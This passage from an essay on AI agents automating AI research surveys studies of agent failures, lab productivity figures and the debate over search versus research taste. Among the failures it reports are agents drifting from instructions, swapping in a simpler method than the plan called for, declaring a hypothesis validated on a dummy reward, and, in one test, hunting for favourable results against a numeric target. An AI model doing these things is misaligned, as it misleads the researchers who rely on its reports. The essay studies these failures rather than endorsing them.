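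Kirgis and colleagues list five recurring failures: poor judgement of what is publishable, unimaginative responses to design flaws, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drifting from instructions. The coauthors disagree about whether the problem is creativity, judgement or a tendency to lock in early beliefs. Some of the failures look like habits from training. An agent trained mostly on tasks that take hours may stop too early on one that should take a week, and training on longer projects could change that. But stopping early doesn't explain why an agent would respond to a correct criticism of its argument by only adding a caveat.

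Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviews are also unreliable. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers and found that another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. But these reviewers were experts on the exact question, and their complaints were specific. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness produced nearly all the same failures, so the first harness probably did not cause them.

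Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents often replaced an exciting claim with a disappointing one when the evidence went against it. By contrast, the models in Epoch AI's test had a number to raise, and they looked for favorable results. A laboratory that gives agents numerical targets may therefore need to check their work more carefully than one that asks them open questions.

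### Four attempts with older models

Much of this has changed since an earlier study. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to turn AI-generated ideas into finished papers, using models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning and evaluation, and Claude Code wrote the software and the papers. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper showing that a plausible way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, doesn't work well. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science, a conference that required AI first authors.

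Trehan and Chopra describe six kinds of failure. The first was a bias towards whatever was common in the training data. One agent was told to search for the newest version of a software library but installed a familiar old one. The agents also drifted from the plan when it became difficult. One project was meant to combine a learned model of an environment with a tree search, but after 1% of the training steps the agent replaced the search with a simpler standard method, which defeated the purpose of the experiment.

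On long projects, the agents forgot earlier decisions and settings. They also announced success too quickly, in one case declaring a hypothesis validated when the experiment had produced only a dummy reward signal. Finally, they lacked practical knowledge and scientific taste. One experiment went ahead even though the method it was supposed to improve on was performing 95% below its published level. Another used a single random starting point, so its result could have been luck.

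By mid-2026, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had overcome many of the software problems, but they still ignored instructions and misjudged evidence. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and budgets, but it fits the researchers' expectation in 2024 that engineering would be automated first.

Trehan and Chopra suggest that models lack judgement partly because scientists rarely publish their failures. Training data can include thousands of papers about methods that worked and almost nothing about the obvious alternatives that didn't. Large laboratories are well placed to fill this gap, since their own agents now produce records of failed experiments every day. Training on those records might teach a model which ideas tend to fail in AI research, but it wouldn't necessarily help in a field that has no such records.

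### What the laboratories report

The companies' own figures show that AI already does a great deal of research work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. One team had stopped holding drop-in sessions for researchers with broken experiments because so few people came.

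A second OpenAI report followed in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same.

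The November figures suggest that some engineering, as well as judgement, is still left for people. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Agents had trouble with this engineering work even inside one of the companies that build them.

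OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. In interviews, they credited people with the ideas the company had sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that its coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. Contributing insights matters more for the feedback loop than writing code, because a limited model would supposedly fail to provide new ideas. This evidence is only testimony, and "helped" could mean anything from suggesting the idea to running the experiment that confirmed it.

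Anthropic instead estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. By its estimate, Claude led 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long people would take to do them, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times.

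METR's estimate of the actual acceleration at Anthropic is higher. On clearly defined tasks, the company's benchmark results were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Both figures can be right, since AI also speeds up work that people lead. But METR couldn't run a controlled experiment, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

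A survey of 101 OpenAI researchers provides another rough, indirect estimate. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. If the remaining 60% could then do the whole team's work, agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In the bottleneck formula, that corresponds to fast agents doing about 40% of the work. The choice was hypothetical, and respondents might answer differently if they actually had to lose colleagues.

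A laboratory could get a firmer estimate by withholding agents from randomly chosen projects and comparing the results. Researchers might be reluctant to take part, given what those at OpenAI say they would give up to keep their agents.

### Can search replace insight?

Many people in the field would argue that AI research rarely needs a brilliant idea. Most progress comes from small improvements to data, training settings and software, and a laboratory can measure whether each one works. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between paradigm shifts, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly assumes that much of AI research is software engineering.

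Many ordinary ideas might add up to a large gain. Suppose agents test 10,000 of them on small models, one in 200 is good, and each good idea makes training 1% more efficient. The 50 good ideas would together raise efficiency by 64%, if they all work in combination. Repeating the tests on the ideas that pass would filter out nearly all the false positives and add roughly 6% to the number of experiments. If each test wrongly passes 5% of the useless ideas, about 500 will get through the first round, 25 the second and about one the third.

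Some evidence supports this approach. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of small models, a task with an automatic score. In research runs by Prime Intellect, an AI company, models without internet access made progress even though they produced no fundamentally new method and the ingredients that worked all resembled ones in the literature. The AI proofs in mathematics also mostly combined known techniques.

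Even a large advance can consist of old techniques, as the training behind reasoning models did. So a search through familiar ideas might sometimes find what later looks like a new paradigm.

The public record is less encouraging so far. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared several fields and found that discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat. It found no dramatic acceleration in optimisations, the kind of small, measurable improvement that search should be best at finding. However, the comparison covers only published discoveries, and AI companies have good reasons to keep their best optimisations secret.

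The usual counter-argument is about research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing. In the example above, a researcher with a success rate of one in 20 would find the same 50 improvements with 1,000 experiments instead of 10,000. That difference hardly matters when an experiment takes a few minutes on one processor, but it becomes decisive when an idea works only at full scale, because even the richest company can't repeat its largest training run a thousand times. A model without taste would therefore do best at finding improvements that show up in inexpensive tests on small models, and could miss the ones that don't.

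Search also needs a score to optimize, and someone has to choose it. An agent can test thousands of ways to lower a model's error, but someone has to decide that lower error should be the laboratory's goal. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question. Their agents' reviewers listed the right faults but treated minor ones as equally important, so better feedback alone might not have fixed the papers.

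Models may be able to learn taste. Prime Intellect found large differences between models in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, which would be surprising if all of them lacked the ability. Reinforcement learning could also train taste if a reliable judge of research provided the reward. It is unclear whether the agents' own reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study could fill that role. They agreed with the experts that both papers were bad, but a reviewer that rejected every paper would have agreed too.

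A laboratory could run a better test by asking a model to rank old research proposals from the laboratory's archives, some of which later succeeded, without seeing the results. The proposals would have to be unpublished and absent from the model's training data. To test whether the model had learned more than the habits of one field, the laboratory could include proposals from a line of research that began after the model was trained.
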